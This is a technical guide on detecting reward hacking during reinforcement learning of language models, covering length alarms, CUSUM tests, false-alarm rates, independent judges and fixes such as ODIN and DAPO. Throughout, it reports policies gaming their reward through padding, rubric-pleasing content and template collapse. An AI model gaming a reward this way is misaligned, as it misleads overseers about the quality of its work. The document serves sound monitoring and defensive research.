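Three-standard-error limits catch sudden changes in output length, including ones far smaller than 30%, but they are poor at catching small, lasting changes. According to the NIST handbook chapter *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a shift of one standard error takes 44 measurements on average to cross such a limit.

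The baseline has to stay fixed. rlwatch has no length alarm, but it uses three-standard-deviation limits for KL divergence, with a rolling baseline by default. Its documentation warns that a rolling baseline "silently follows slow drift." Suppose length grows by 5 tokens per measurement and the baseline is the average of the previous 20 measurements. Length then stays about 53 tokens above the baseline. With a standard error of 22 tokens, the limit is 66, so outputs could double in length without reliably setting off the alarm.

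A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that point the same way:

Uₜ = max(0, Uₜ₋₁ + xₜ − x₀ − k)

Dₜ = max(0, Dₜ₋₁ + x₀ − xₜ − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the alarm fires when either exceeds h. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from accumulating. NIST suggests setting k to half the shift the team wants to detect, and h to 4 or 5 standard errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), which applies the test to machine-learning data, similarly lists k = s/2 and h = 4s as common settings. With k = s/2, a shift of one standard error takes about 8 measurements to detect at h = 4s and about 10 at h = 5s, compared with 44 for control limits.

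CUSUM also accumulates any error in the baseline. If the baseline is one standard error too low, the alarm will go off after about 8 to 10 measurements even though nothing has changed. The alarm will also go off when output length grows slowly in a healthy reasoning run. The standard settings assume normally distributed measurements. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) warns that when this assumption fails, the time between false alarms can be much shorter or longer than intended. It recommends estimating the limits by resampling data from normal operation, with a limit that depends on how long ago the sum was last zero.

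A simpler way to detect drift is to wait for a long streak of changes in the same direction. The detector in rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* fires when the mean reward moves in one direction for 50 consecutive steps and changes by at least 0.1 in total. This rule would almost never fire on mean length, because noise between steps would break the streak. According to the documentation, drift can be legitimate learning, so this detector only issues warnings, while the library's other alarms can also be critical.

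The remaining alarm watches the relationship between length and reward. Let rₜ be the correlation between them after subtracting each prompt's mean from both, so that the alarm compares outputs to the same prompt. With n outputs to G prompts, the alarm fires when

|atanh(rₜ) − atanh(r₀)| > 3/√(n − G − 2)

The atanh function keeps the noise roughly the same size at every correlation. The formula assumes well-behaved lengths, so resampling whole prompts gives a safer limit. This alarm can detect that a policy has learned a kind of padding or brevity that the scorer overvalues, while such outputs are still too rare to move the mean.

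An alarm triggered by a change in the correlation between length and reward fails when the scorer has favored length from the start, because the correlation may not change. A fixed cutoff doesn't solve this. A cutoff of 0.7, for example, would have flagged only one of the three reward models that Singhal and colleagues audited for length, although outputs lengthened under all three. A positive cutoff also misses a scorer that favors short answers.

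How a team pools the data also matters. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports a correlation between reward and the number of reasoning passages in each output, using all outputs from the 100 steps before training collapsed. This is a sensible way to study a failed run, but it requires knowing when the collapse began. Pooling steps can also create a correlation that doesn't exist within any single step. If reward and length both rise over the 100 steps, they will be correlated in the pooled data even if longer answers to the same prompt never score higher.

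### Healthy runs get many chances to set off an alarm

A three-standard-error limit produces one false alarm per 371 measurements on average, so a 500-step run measured at every step has a 74% chance of at least one. CUSUM with k = s/2 and h = 5s does only slightly better. NIST gives an average of 930 measurements between false alarms for one direction. Watching both directions cuts that to about 465, so about two thirds of healthy 500-step runs would have a false alarm.

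Measuring the fixed prompt set every 25 steps gives 20 measurements instead of 500. The chance of a false alarm then falls to about 5% for control limits and at most about 4% for CUSUM. These figures cover only sampling noise, so a healthy policy whose outputs really change in length will set off the alarms much more often.

### One run through all four

This example uses invented data. A team measures the 64 fixed prompts, with 8 outputs each, every 25 steps. The baseline length is 1,200 tokens, the standard error is 22, and the baseline correlation between length and reward is 0.20. The thresholds are:

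- a 30% change, which means a mean below 840 or above 1,560 tokens
- three standard errors, which means a mean below 1,134 or above 1,266 tokens
- CUSUM with k = 11 and h = 110
- a correlation below 0.06 or above 0.33

An asterisk marks a value beyond its control limit, CUSUM threshold or correlation limit. The downward CUSUM stays at zero throughout.

| Step | Mean length | Upward CUSUM | Correlation | Truncation rate |
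|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,190 | 0 | 0.19 | 3% |
| 50 | 1,212 | 1 | 0.22 | 4% |
| 75 | 1,205 | 0 | 0.18 | 3% |
| 100 | 1,228 | 17 | 0.21 | 4% |
| 125 | 1,221 | 27 | 0.25 | 3% |
| 150 | 1,247 | 63 | 0.28 | 4% |
| 175 | 1,238 | 90 | 0.31 | 4% |
| 200 | 1,262 | 141* | 0.37* | 5% |
| 225 | 1,290* | 220* | 0.41* | 5% |
| 250 | 1,345* | 354* | 0.35* | 8% |
| 275 | 1,450* | 593* | 0.24 | 10% |
| 300 | 1,590* | 972* | 0.17 | 13% |

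Suppose quality, as scored by an independent judge, starts to fall at step 250. CUSUM and the correlation alarm give 50 steps of warning, and the control limits give 25. The 30% alarm fires at step 300, 50 steps after the decline starts, and an alarm for doubled length never fires.

By step 275 in this example, the correlation is back within its limits because nearly every output now contains the same padding, and length no longer separates high-scoring outputs from low-scoring ones. An alarm should therefore stay open until someone has investigated it, even if the measurement returns to normal.

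The slow growth here favors CUSUM. If the mean had jumped from 1,200 to 1,600 tokens between two measurements, all three length alarms would have fired together. If the judge had instead found that quality was rising, the alarms would still have fired at the steps shown in the table.

### Watch both directions, and truncation separately

The alarm needs separate thresholds for growth and shrinkage, because outputs shrank in some exploited runs, such as the medical and forecasting ones. The two thresholds don't have to be equally far from the baseline, since past healthy runs may have varied much more in one direction. But the team should count false alarms from both thresholds together.

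Truncation needs its own threshold because the length limit can make a growth alarm impossible to trigger. If the mean output length starts at 1,600 tokens and the limit is 2,000, the mean can rise by at most 25%, so a 30% alarm can never fire. The length limit also kept the 30% alarm from firing in the Stack run.

The published 20% threshold for truncation has the same problem as the other fixed numbers. In the invented run, truncation more than triples without reaching 20%. On a set of hard reasoning problems, a healthy policy might start above 20%. The change from the starting rate is more informative, and past runs of the same task can be used to set a limit on that change.

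### Most alarms may be false

Suppose 20% of runs exploit the reward, and a length alarm fires in 70% of those and 40% of healthy runs. In 100 runs, it catches 14 of the 20 exploited ones and flags 32 of the 80 healthy ones. Only 14 of its 46 alarms, or 30%, are true. In general, with π for the share of exploited runs, a for the share of them that set off the alarm and f for the share of healthy runs that do,

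share of alarms that are true = πa / (πa + (1 − π)f)

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every exploited run. If the alarm caught all 20 exploited runs, 38% of alarms would be true. If it still caught 14 but fired in 10% of healthy runs, 64% would be true. The share of true alarms also depends heavily on how common exploitation is. If 5% of runs were exploited, about 8% of the original alarm's warnings would be true.

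Requiring a second signal can make a large difference. Suppose another measure fires in 80% of exploited runs and 10% of healthy ones.

| Rule | Exploited runs flagged, of 20 | Healthy runs flagged, of 80 | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 14 | 32 | 30% |
| Either signal | 18.8 | 36.8 | 34% |
| Both signals, unrelated errors | 11.2 | 3.2 | 78% |
| Both signals, related errors | 11.2 | 9.6 | 54% |

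The last row assumes that the second signal fires in 30% of the healthy runs that set off the length alarm. This is likely if both signals respond to the same thing, for example if the second comes from a judge that gives longer answers higher scores. The second signal should therefore have different weaknesses from length. Requiring both signals also reduces the share of exploited runs the team catches from 70% to 56%.

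Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, measured this problem on small policies about the size of GPT-2. Abahana compared each prompt's outputs at successive checkpoints and counted a case as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a Claude judge's score fell. Abahana then used a logistic regression to predict these cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint, including length, repetition, KL divergence and the judges' scores. The regression caught 79% of them, but only 17% of its alarms were correct, because just 6.6% of the test cases were reward hacking. That is about 30 cases caught, 8 missed and 150 false alarms.

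Abahana also tried a random forest. Given one case of reward hacking and one other case, it ranked the reward hacking higher 81% of the time, compared with 82% for the regression. But at the cutoffs used, it raised only about 17 alarms, of which 4 were correct. The choice of cutoff mattered far more than the small difference in ranking.

These results may overstate how well the method would work on a new run, because the same prompts and training runs appeared in both the training and test data. Length alone would have done much worse. Its correlation with reward hacking was only 0.083, and outputs were getting shorter on average in both groups, so an alarm triggered by increasing length would have been of little use. Abahana recommends using such warnings to decide which prompts and checkpoints to review first.

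### Calibrating on past healthy runs

Because false alarms matter so much, a threshold is best set from healthy runs with the same type of task, recipe, length limit and loss averaging as the run being monitored. Whoever labels these runs healthy should use quality checks and sampled outputs, without seeing the length curves. Wang and colleagues took a similar precaution when five of them checked, blind, whether the planted shortcuts were visible around the onsets their rule had found.

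For each healthy run, the team computes the alarm's measurement at every step and records the largest value. This is the largest change in length for a percentage alarm, and the highest value of either sum for CUSUM. The team then sets the threshold at the highest of these recorded values. If the next healthy run resembles the n past ones, its chance of exceeding the threshold is 1/(n + 1), or 25% with three past runs, 10% with nine and 5% with nineteen. Since each recorded value covers a whole run, the calculation already accounts for checking the alarm at every step, and it doesn't assume normally distributed data.

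Suppose nine healthy chat runs had maximum changes in output length of 5%, 6%, 8%, 9%, 11%, 12%, 14%, 17% and 22%. A threshold of 22% gives a 10% chance of a false alarm in the next healthy run. If the team accepts a 20% chance, it can use the second-highest value, 17%.

The threshold then needs testing on exploited runs to see how many it catches and how early. A team that has none can create some with little compute by planting a known bias in the judge used to train a small model, as Wang and colleagues did. If the threshold catches hardly any exploited runs, length isn't a useful alarm for that task, and lowering the threshold will mostly add false alarms.

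Each type of task needs its own calibration, and the baseline may need to be different too:

- In chat, a flat baseline is reasonable, because policies can improve without writing more, as Qwen3-8B did with GR3. The team should calibrate factual questions and open-ended requests separately, and decide whether a run that improves but doubles its length counts as healthy.
- In summarization, healthy growth can be modest in tokens but large as a percentage. The news summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy grew by 38%, so a 30% alarm would have fired on a policy whose Reddit summaries people preferred to human-written ones.
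- In reasoning, the baseline should follow the growth seen in healthy runs. If past runs had typically doubled their length by step 200, the alarm should compare the new run with that doubled length, and it should also fire if outputs have barely grown.

A change to the training recipe can make old thresholds unreliable. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more outputs per prompt makes exploitation begin earlier, and that ordering prompts from easy to hard makes exploitation worse. After such a change, the team should treat the old threshold as provisional and read more outputs early in the run.

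Early steps are often noisy, so many alarms have a warm-up period during which they can't fire. The suggested warm-up in rlwatch for its reward-drift detector is 100 or 200 steps when the reward normally climbs for a long time. That could be too long for a length alarm, because exploitation began before step 100 in two of the six runs for which Wang and colleagues dated its onset. If the baseline comes from measurements of the starting model, the alarm can work from the first step.

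A team with no past runs can start with two thresholds, a 30% change in output length in either direction and a CUSUM limit based on the noise it has measured. Crossing either one should only prompt the team to read some outputs. The team should save every length curve and record whether the run turned out to be healthy. After nine healthy runs of the same kind, it can replace both thresholds with ones based on those runs.

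## Confirming an alarm and responding to it

A length alarm may well be false, so a team needs checks that take little enough effort to run after every alarm. Training can continue briefly during the first checks. In five of the six runs where Wang and colleagues saw a policy exploit a planted bias, use of the shortcut grew by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset. The team should save the current policy as soon as the alarm sounds, keep the older checkpoints, and try to reach a decision within a few dozen steps.

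### Read outputs from before and after

Reading outputs takes someone's time but almost no compute. For each of about 20 fixed prompts, the reader gets one output from the baseline and one from the current policy, in random order, without the step number or the reward. If an exploit appears in 16% of the current policy's outputs, 20 of them have a 97% chance of including it at least once. If it appears in only 5%, the chance is 64%, and the reader needs about 60 outputs to reach 95%. Adding some of the highest-scoring outputs helps, because a shortcut that raises the reward should be more common among them.

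Once the reader suspects a particular shortcut, a text search can often count it at every saved step. Wang and colleagues recommend counting at widely spaced checkpoints first, then reading more closely around the point where the shortcut becomes common. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can show that something went wrong, but not when. In one of their development runs, an automated auditor compared only those two and dated the exploitation to step 631, although it began at step 116.

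People can apply this kind of check consistently. In the blind check of the planted shortcuts described earlier, pairs of the five researchers gave the same label 85% of the time on average. But the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, and someone investigating a length alarm usually doesn't.

### Compare outputs of similar length

The team can then use the stored rewards to check whether the reward rose only because output length changed. For each prompt, they compare the reward for an old output with the reward for a new one of similar length (within about 10%). If the new outputs score no higher, the rise in reward came from writing more (or less). If they score higher, the policy has changed in some other way that the scorer rewards, which could be an improvement or a different exploit.

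Each pair of outputs should come from the same prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured how the number of false claims changed as policies met more of their rubric's criteria. In the pooled data from all prompts, false claims and rubric scores seemed unrelated or even inversely related, because hard prompts produced both low rubric scores and more errors. Within each prompt, false claims rose with the rubric score.

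A team can also compare whole policies this way. *ODIN* (2024), a study of length bias in reward models, plots each policy's win score against its average length and counts a training method as better only if its best policies score higher at the same length. If old and new outputs rarely overlap in length, the team should skip this comparison and use an independent judge.

### Score a sample with an independent judge

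Two hundred prompts are enough for a first comparison, since a 60% win rate on that many is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge should see each pair in both orders because many judges favor the response in a particular position.

A judge's knowledge of the scoring matters as much as its capability. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical questions, using a strong judge and a written rubric. Three frontier models then compared the trained policy with the starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

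The average response in that run became 2.8 times as long, so either published length threshold would have triggered an alarm. A team that checked the alarm with a better judge and the same rubric would have dismissed it. Much of the disagreement comes from the rubrics. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other faults.

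The rubric-free verdict isn't neutral either. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score conciseness, so they may have been harder on long answers than patients or doctors would be. The trained policy's score on HealthBench also kept improving, though HealthBench's rubrics, too, mostly reward answers for including information. It is safest to collect both verdicts and have someone who knows the subject read some of the cases where they differ.

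### Signals that can support or contradict length

Several other measurements can help when the judge's verdict is unclear or too expensive to repeat often.

**The self-gap.** Mahmoud and colleagues devised this measure for rubric-based training. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten outputs for each of 300 prompts, and compute how probable each output is under the same policy with and without the rubric. With ℓ as the average log-probability per token, the self-gap is

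Δ = average of [ℓ(output given prompt) − ℓ(output given prompt and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy writes much the same way with or without the rubric. If the gap stops closing while the reward keeps rising, the policy is probably learning something other than the rubric's criteria.

In four runs, the correlation between the self-gap and the average reward from the three frontier judges was between 0.91 and 0.97. The researchers also used the self-gap to choose a stopping point for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all trained on medical questions with a weak judge. Stopping where the self-gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best reward from the frontier judges, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping where the training reward peaked.

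Those losses are small because the frontier judges' reward was nearly flat after its peak. The loss was larger on HealthBench, where the 7-billion-parameter policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its improvement.

The self-gap is better for choosing a checkpoint than for giving early warning, because a peak is visible only after later readings fall below it. With readings every 25 steps, waiting for three lower ones takes 75 steps. The self-gap also can't detect a flaw in the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model.

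Outputs in these runs grew more under the weak judge than the strong one in both subjects, 4.1-fold versus 2.8-fold in medicine and 2.4-fold versus 1.6-fold in science. But an alarm set at 2.5 times the starting length would have flagged the medical run with the strong judge and missed the science run with the weak one.

**Reward spread and entropy.** GRPO already computes the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked this spread while training small models as agents in simple games. With PPO on FrozenLake, a navigation game, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On a gambling task, the spread reached its lowest point around step 70, and the reward peaked at step 120 before declining. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the spread and the reward collapsed together near step 10, so the spread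 gave no warning.

Reward fell in these runs, so they are better evidence about collapse in general than about exploitation hidden by a rising reward. A smaller spread in reward can also be a sign of success. If each attempt scores 0 or 1, raising the success rate from 50% to 95% cuts the standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.22. The spread is therefore most useful alongside the average reward, since a drop in spread without an improvement in reward needs an explanation.

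*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between reward variance and response length. A weak correlation is useful in a second signal because the two measures are less likely to raise the same false alarm. It doesn't show that either measure detects exploitation.

Entropy is harder to recommend. In the original RAGEN experiments, it often became unstable before performance fell, but in RAGEN-2 its correlation with task success was slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14. RAGEN-2 explains that a policy can vary the wording of its reasoning while ignoring the problem it was given, a failure called template collapse.

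One test for template collapse computes the probability that the policy assigns to each passage of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. Retrieval accuracy is the share of passages that are most probable under their own prompt. With 64 prompts, completely generic reasoning would score about 1.6%. In the reported training runs, this accuracy fell well before task success did, and the best measure of this type had a correlation of 0.39 with success. The test needs no second model, but scoring 512 passages under 64 prompts takes 32,768 calculations, so a large run would use a sample.

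Reasoning also became shorter in all eight runs whose lengths are plotted in the paper, including a Sokoban run that used the paper's remedy for template collapse. Shortening alone therefore doesn't distinguish a run that used the remedy from one that didn't.

**The Cluster Separation Index.** Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. Inside this model, each output becomes a point, and outputs that exploit the reward tend to land far from the starting model's outputs. The index groups the current policy's points into clusters and computes

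CSI = Σ (number of outputs in cluster × distance from its center to the nearest starting output)

Suppose 400 outputs form one cluster at a distance of 2, so the index is 800. If 100 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 20, the index rises to 2,600. Because the index is a sum, readings are comparable only if they use the same number of outputs.

In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The jump marks when the outliers appeared, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method has some delay, though they describe the detection as timely. The index works only inside their type of reward model, InfoRM, so a team that trains its policy with another reward model has to train an InfoRM model before it can use the index.

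**An agent that reads the logs.** Wang and colleagues, who planted the biases in judges, also built a language-model agent that investigates a run's records. It can read the prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics, sample outputs, run calculations and track its hypotheses. Across the six exploited runs, the better version's estimates of when exploitation began were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the run where the shortcut spread most slowly. General-purpose coding agents were off by totals of 198 to 420 steps. The agent cost about $0.05 per run, compared with $1.56 for a coding agent built on Claude Opus. A simpler monitor that checked sampled steps separately cost less than a cent but missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

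The agent read complete logs after training, so its accuracy doesn't show how early it would catch an exploit during training. The results cover only exploited runs, so they give no false alarm rate. The agent's explanations also need checking. One version dated the exploit in the run with polite closings to within 15 steps but labeled it "verbosity inflation." A team that trusted the label might have added a length penalty without correcting the judge's preference for polite closings.

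| Signal | Access needed | Cost | Evidence of lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward spread | Rewards for several outputs per prompt | Almost none | About 50 steps in two of three PPO runs on games; none in the third |
| Entropy | The policy's token probabilities | Almost none | Inconsistent |
| Retrieval accuracy | The policy's log-probabilities | Extra scoring, no second model | Fell before task success; no step counts |
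| Self-gap | Log-probabilities and a written rubric | 3,000 outputs per reading | Peaked within 100 steps of the best quality, but visible only afterwards |
| Cluster Separation Index | An InfoRM reward model and the starting policy's outputs | Training that model and running it on test prompts | Jump at steps 600–700, with no separate date for the loss of quality |
| Log-reading agent | Stored prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics | About $0.05 per run | None; it read finished runs |

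Reward spread is the obvious signal to record in every GRPO run. After an alarm, the log-reading agent is worth running because it costs only a few cents, and the self-gap is worth computing on saved checkpoints if the team suspects a weak judge. The team should not use any of these signals to clear a run that an independent judge rates as worse.

### Continue, roll back or change the reward

If the independent judges prefer the new outputs and the readers find no shortcut, training can continue. The team should record a false alarm and use the current length as a temporary baseline, because otherwise the alarm will stay on. The team should judge the outputs again at the next alarm, so that a series of small, accepted increases doesn't go unexamined.

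If quality has fallen, the team has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, ideally one from before the shortcut began to spread, which may be well before the alarm. Continuing to train a damaged policy is risky because it may not recover. In the RAGEN experiments, recovery became unlikely once the gradient norm had spiked, and the collapsed household agent described earlier never recovered, even after its harmful training signal was removed.

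Rolling back without changing anything else gives the policy another chance to find the same flaw. Because the onset varies between repeats of one recipe, the second attempt may last longer or fail sooner. If the earlier checkpoint is already good enough, the team can simply keep it. Otherwise the evidence from the checks suggests what to repair:

| What the checks found | Likely fault | Repair |
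|---|---|---|
| Training score rises, but a stronger judge with the same rubric sees no gain | The training judge credits things that aren't there | Use a stronger judge |
| Both rubric scores rise, but rubric-free judges prefer the old outputs | The rubric leaves out important faults | Add criteria for errors and irrelevant material |
| Reward gain disappears at matched length | The scorer favors long or short answers | Retrain the reward model or adjust the reward for length |
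| Accuracy recovers when the length limit is raised | The limit cuts off sound reasoning | Raise the limit |

Switching to a stronger judge may solve only part of the problem. In the medical runs, replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss in overall quality, scored without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95. In the science runs, it reduced the loss from 1.65 to 0.31.

### Removing length from the reward model

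*ODIN* introduced an influential way to fix a reward model that favors long answers. The reward model gets two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. Developers train one head to score quality and the other to capture the effect of length, then use only the quality head in reinforcement learning.

The main loss asks the sum of the two scores, Q for quality and L for length, to predict which answer people preferred:

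ranking loss = −log σ(Q₁ + L₁ − Q₂ − L₂)

Here answer 1 is the preferred one, and σ is the sigmoid function. A second loss separates the heads:

length loss = |corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

The second loss is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect one. A third loss pushes the two heads' weights toward perpendicular, so that the heads use different features of the network. The researchers also fix the scale of the weights, because a quality head with all its weights at zero would minimize the second and third losses without learning anything.

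On held-out comparisons, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The researchers then trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best policies trained with ODIN beat the best policies trained with the ordinary reward model, even when reward clipping and a length penalty were added to the ordinary model's training. Eight students who compared outputs of similar average length also preferred ODIN's.

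ODIN's reward model probably still had some length bias. It chose correctly 82.4% of the time when the preferred answer was longer, but only 45.4% of the time when it was shorter, up from 39.3% for the ordinary model. This is possibly because the length loss measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, which can be zero even if the model still favors the longer of two answers to the same prompt. GRPO relies on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

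Correlation also misses curved relationships. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) instead uses mutual information, which measures dependence of any shape. Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so the method minimizes an upper bound on it during training. Whichever method a team uses, it should repeat the padding tests on the repaired model, using pairs of answers to the same prompt.

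### Penalizing only the longest outputs

For reasoning tasks checked by a program, *DAPO* (2025) leaves most lengths alone and penalizes outputs near the limit. With a maximum length M and a penalty zone of width C, the penalty for an output of n tokens is

- 0 if n ≤ M − C
- (M − C − n)/C if M − C < n ≤ M
- −1 if n > M

The training code adds this penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The DAPO run used M = 20,480 and C = 4,096, so the penalty began at 16,384 tokens. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the penalty zone, would score 0.5. A correct answer at the limit would score 0, still more than any wrong answer.

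When every answer in a group is wrong, the penalty alone determines the advantages, as the length bonus described earlier does, so the policy learns to write less. DAPO's full recipe avoids this by discarding prompts with no correct answers. A team that copies the penalty should check that its own code also discards them.

The researchers added their techniques to GRPO one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Plain GRPO scored 30% on AIME. Excluding truncated outputs from the updates raised the score to 36%, loosening the limit on how fast unlikely tokens can become more probable raised it to 38%, and adding the length penalty raised it to 41%. The complete recipe scored 50%. Each gain depends on which techniques were already in use, so the penalty might add more or less than 3 points in a different recipe.

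GR3, the multiplicative adjustment tested on chat models, is an alternative to DAPO's penalty when outputs are too long but far below the token limit. DAPO's penalty would not affect a chat policy that doubled its answers from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens under a limit of 20,000.

### Should truncated outputs count as failures?

Researchers disagree about whether to leave truncated outputs out of the updates, a practice known as masking or overlong filtering. *DAPO* argues for masking because counting a truncated output as a failure can punish sound reasoning that only ran out of space. Masking made training more stable and came with the 6-point gain on AIME.

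kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a 2026 blog post, argues that masking removes the pressure to finish. Users will still receive the unfinished answers, but the policy never learns to avoid them. Long outputs are also more common on hard problems, so masking removes more of the training signal where the policy needs it most.

The post also points out that DAPO-style masking distorts the updates from the remaining outputs, because the code computes advantages before masking. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct, one is wrong and two are truncated, with the truncated ones scored as wrong. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the finished wrong answer gets −0.58. Excluding the truncated outputs first would have given +1 and −1. Masking afterward therefore reinforces the correct answer more and penalizes the wrong one less.

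Evidence from real runs on whether masking helps is mixed. According to verl's documentation, which kalomaze quotes, most of the DAPO experiments, including the best one, didn't use masking because it overlapped with the length penalty. The Open-R1 project called masking essential for stability, then saw its rewards rise while its test scores fell. Its developers blamed small batches, while kalomaze suspects masking but admits that too much else differed to prove it.

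*VL Norm* (2025) compared masking with a length penalty on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using a model with 3 billion parameters. Masking produced the longest outputs and the length penalty produced the shortest, as expected from kalomaze's argument. Neither worked well, but the paper was comparing them with its own method for averaging the loss, which scored highest.

To decide whether to mask truncated outputs or count them as failures on its own task, a team can let the saved policy continue a sample of them under a higher limit. If many reach correct answers, the limit is too low, and counting them as failures penalizes good reasoning. If most repeat themselves or wander, they are real failures, and masking them would remove the penalty that trains the policy to avoid them. The length log should still include every masked output.

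### What a steady length means after the change

Each of these remedies makes a steady length curve weaker evidence that a run is healthy. In an earlier example, 20% of runs exploited the reward, and the alarm fired in 70% of those and 40% of healthy ones. When that alarm does not fire, the chance of exploitation falls from 20% to 11%. If a length penalty keeps outputs so steady that the alarm fires in only 10% of runs, whether or not they are healthy, the chance stays at 20% when the alarm does not fire.

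A length alarm can still be informative after a team adds a length penalty or corrects the reward model's bias toward long outputs. If outputs grow despite a penalty, the policy is gaining more reward than the penalty removes, and the team should find out where that reward comes from. If they grow after the reward model has been corrected, the cause may be leftover bias, the way the loss is averaged, or a feature that takes more words, such as lists or disclaimers.

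After a team fixes a length bias, the policy may also start exploiting a different flaw. The medical checker's policy developed new exploits after each repair, but this evidence is indirect because its scorer never favored length. *ODIN* measures exploitation mainly by length and leaves other kinds to future work, so its results don't show whether the policies began exploiting something else. Until someone tests this, the team should assume that other biases remain.

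### What to log from then on

The team should log the reward before and after any length adjustment as separate curves. If the adjusted reward rises while the original stays flat, the policy is only learning to avoid the penalty. With ODIN, the length head doesn't affect policy training, but it can serve as a monitor with almost no overhead. If its score rises, the policy is producing more of whatever the reward model associates with long answers.

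With a DAPO-style length penalty, average length matters less than the share of outputs just below the penalty threshold of 16,384 tokens. Growth in that share would suggest that the policy is learning to stop before the penalty starts, whether or not it has finished the problem.

Rubric-based runs have a more direct replacement, which Mahmoud and colleagues call the exploitation rate. It takes the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measures the share, by rubric weight, that all three frontier judges reject. In medicine, the rate rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Running three frontier judges is expensive, but a team could run one of them on a few dozen prompts and watch the trend. The team should also plot criteria that reward inclusion separately from those that penalize faults.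 In the medical run with the strong judge, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

For chat, a simple script can track the most common closing sentences, the number of headings and list items, and the share of outputs that contain self-praise or a claim to have met the request. For agents, the team needs to track the reward spread and, if it has the resources, retrieval accuracy.

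The old length threshold no longer applies, and all of these measures need new baselines taken from the checkpoint where training resumes. Until the team has completed several runs with the new reward, an independent judge should compare outputs regularly, even without an alarm.
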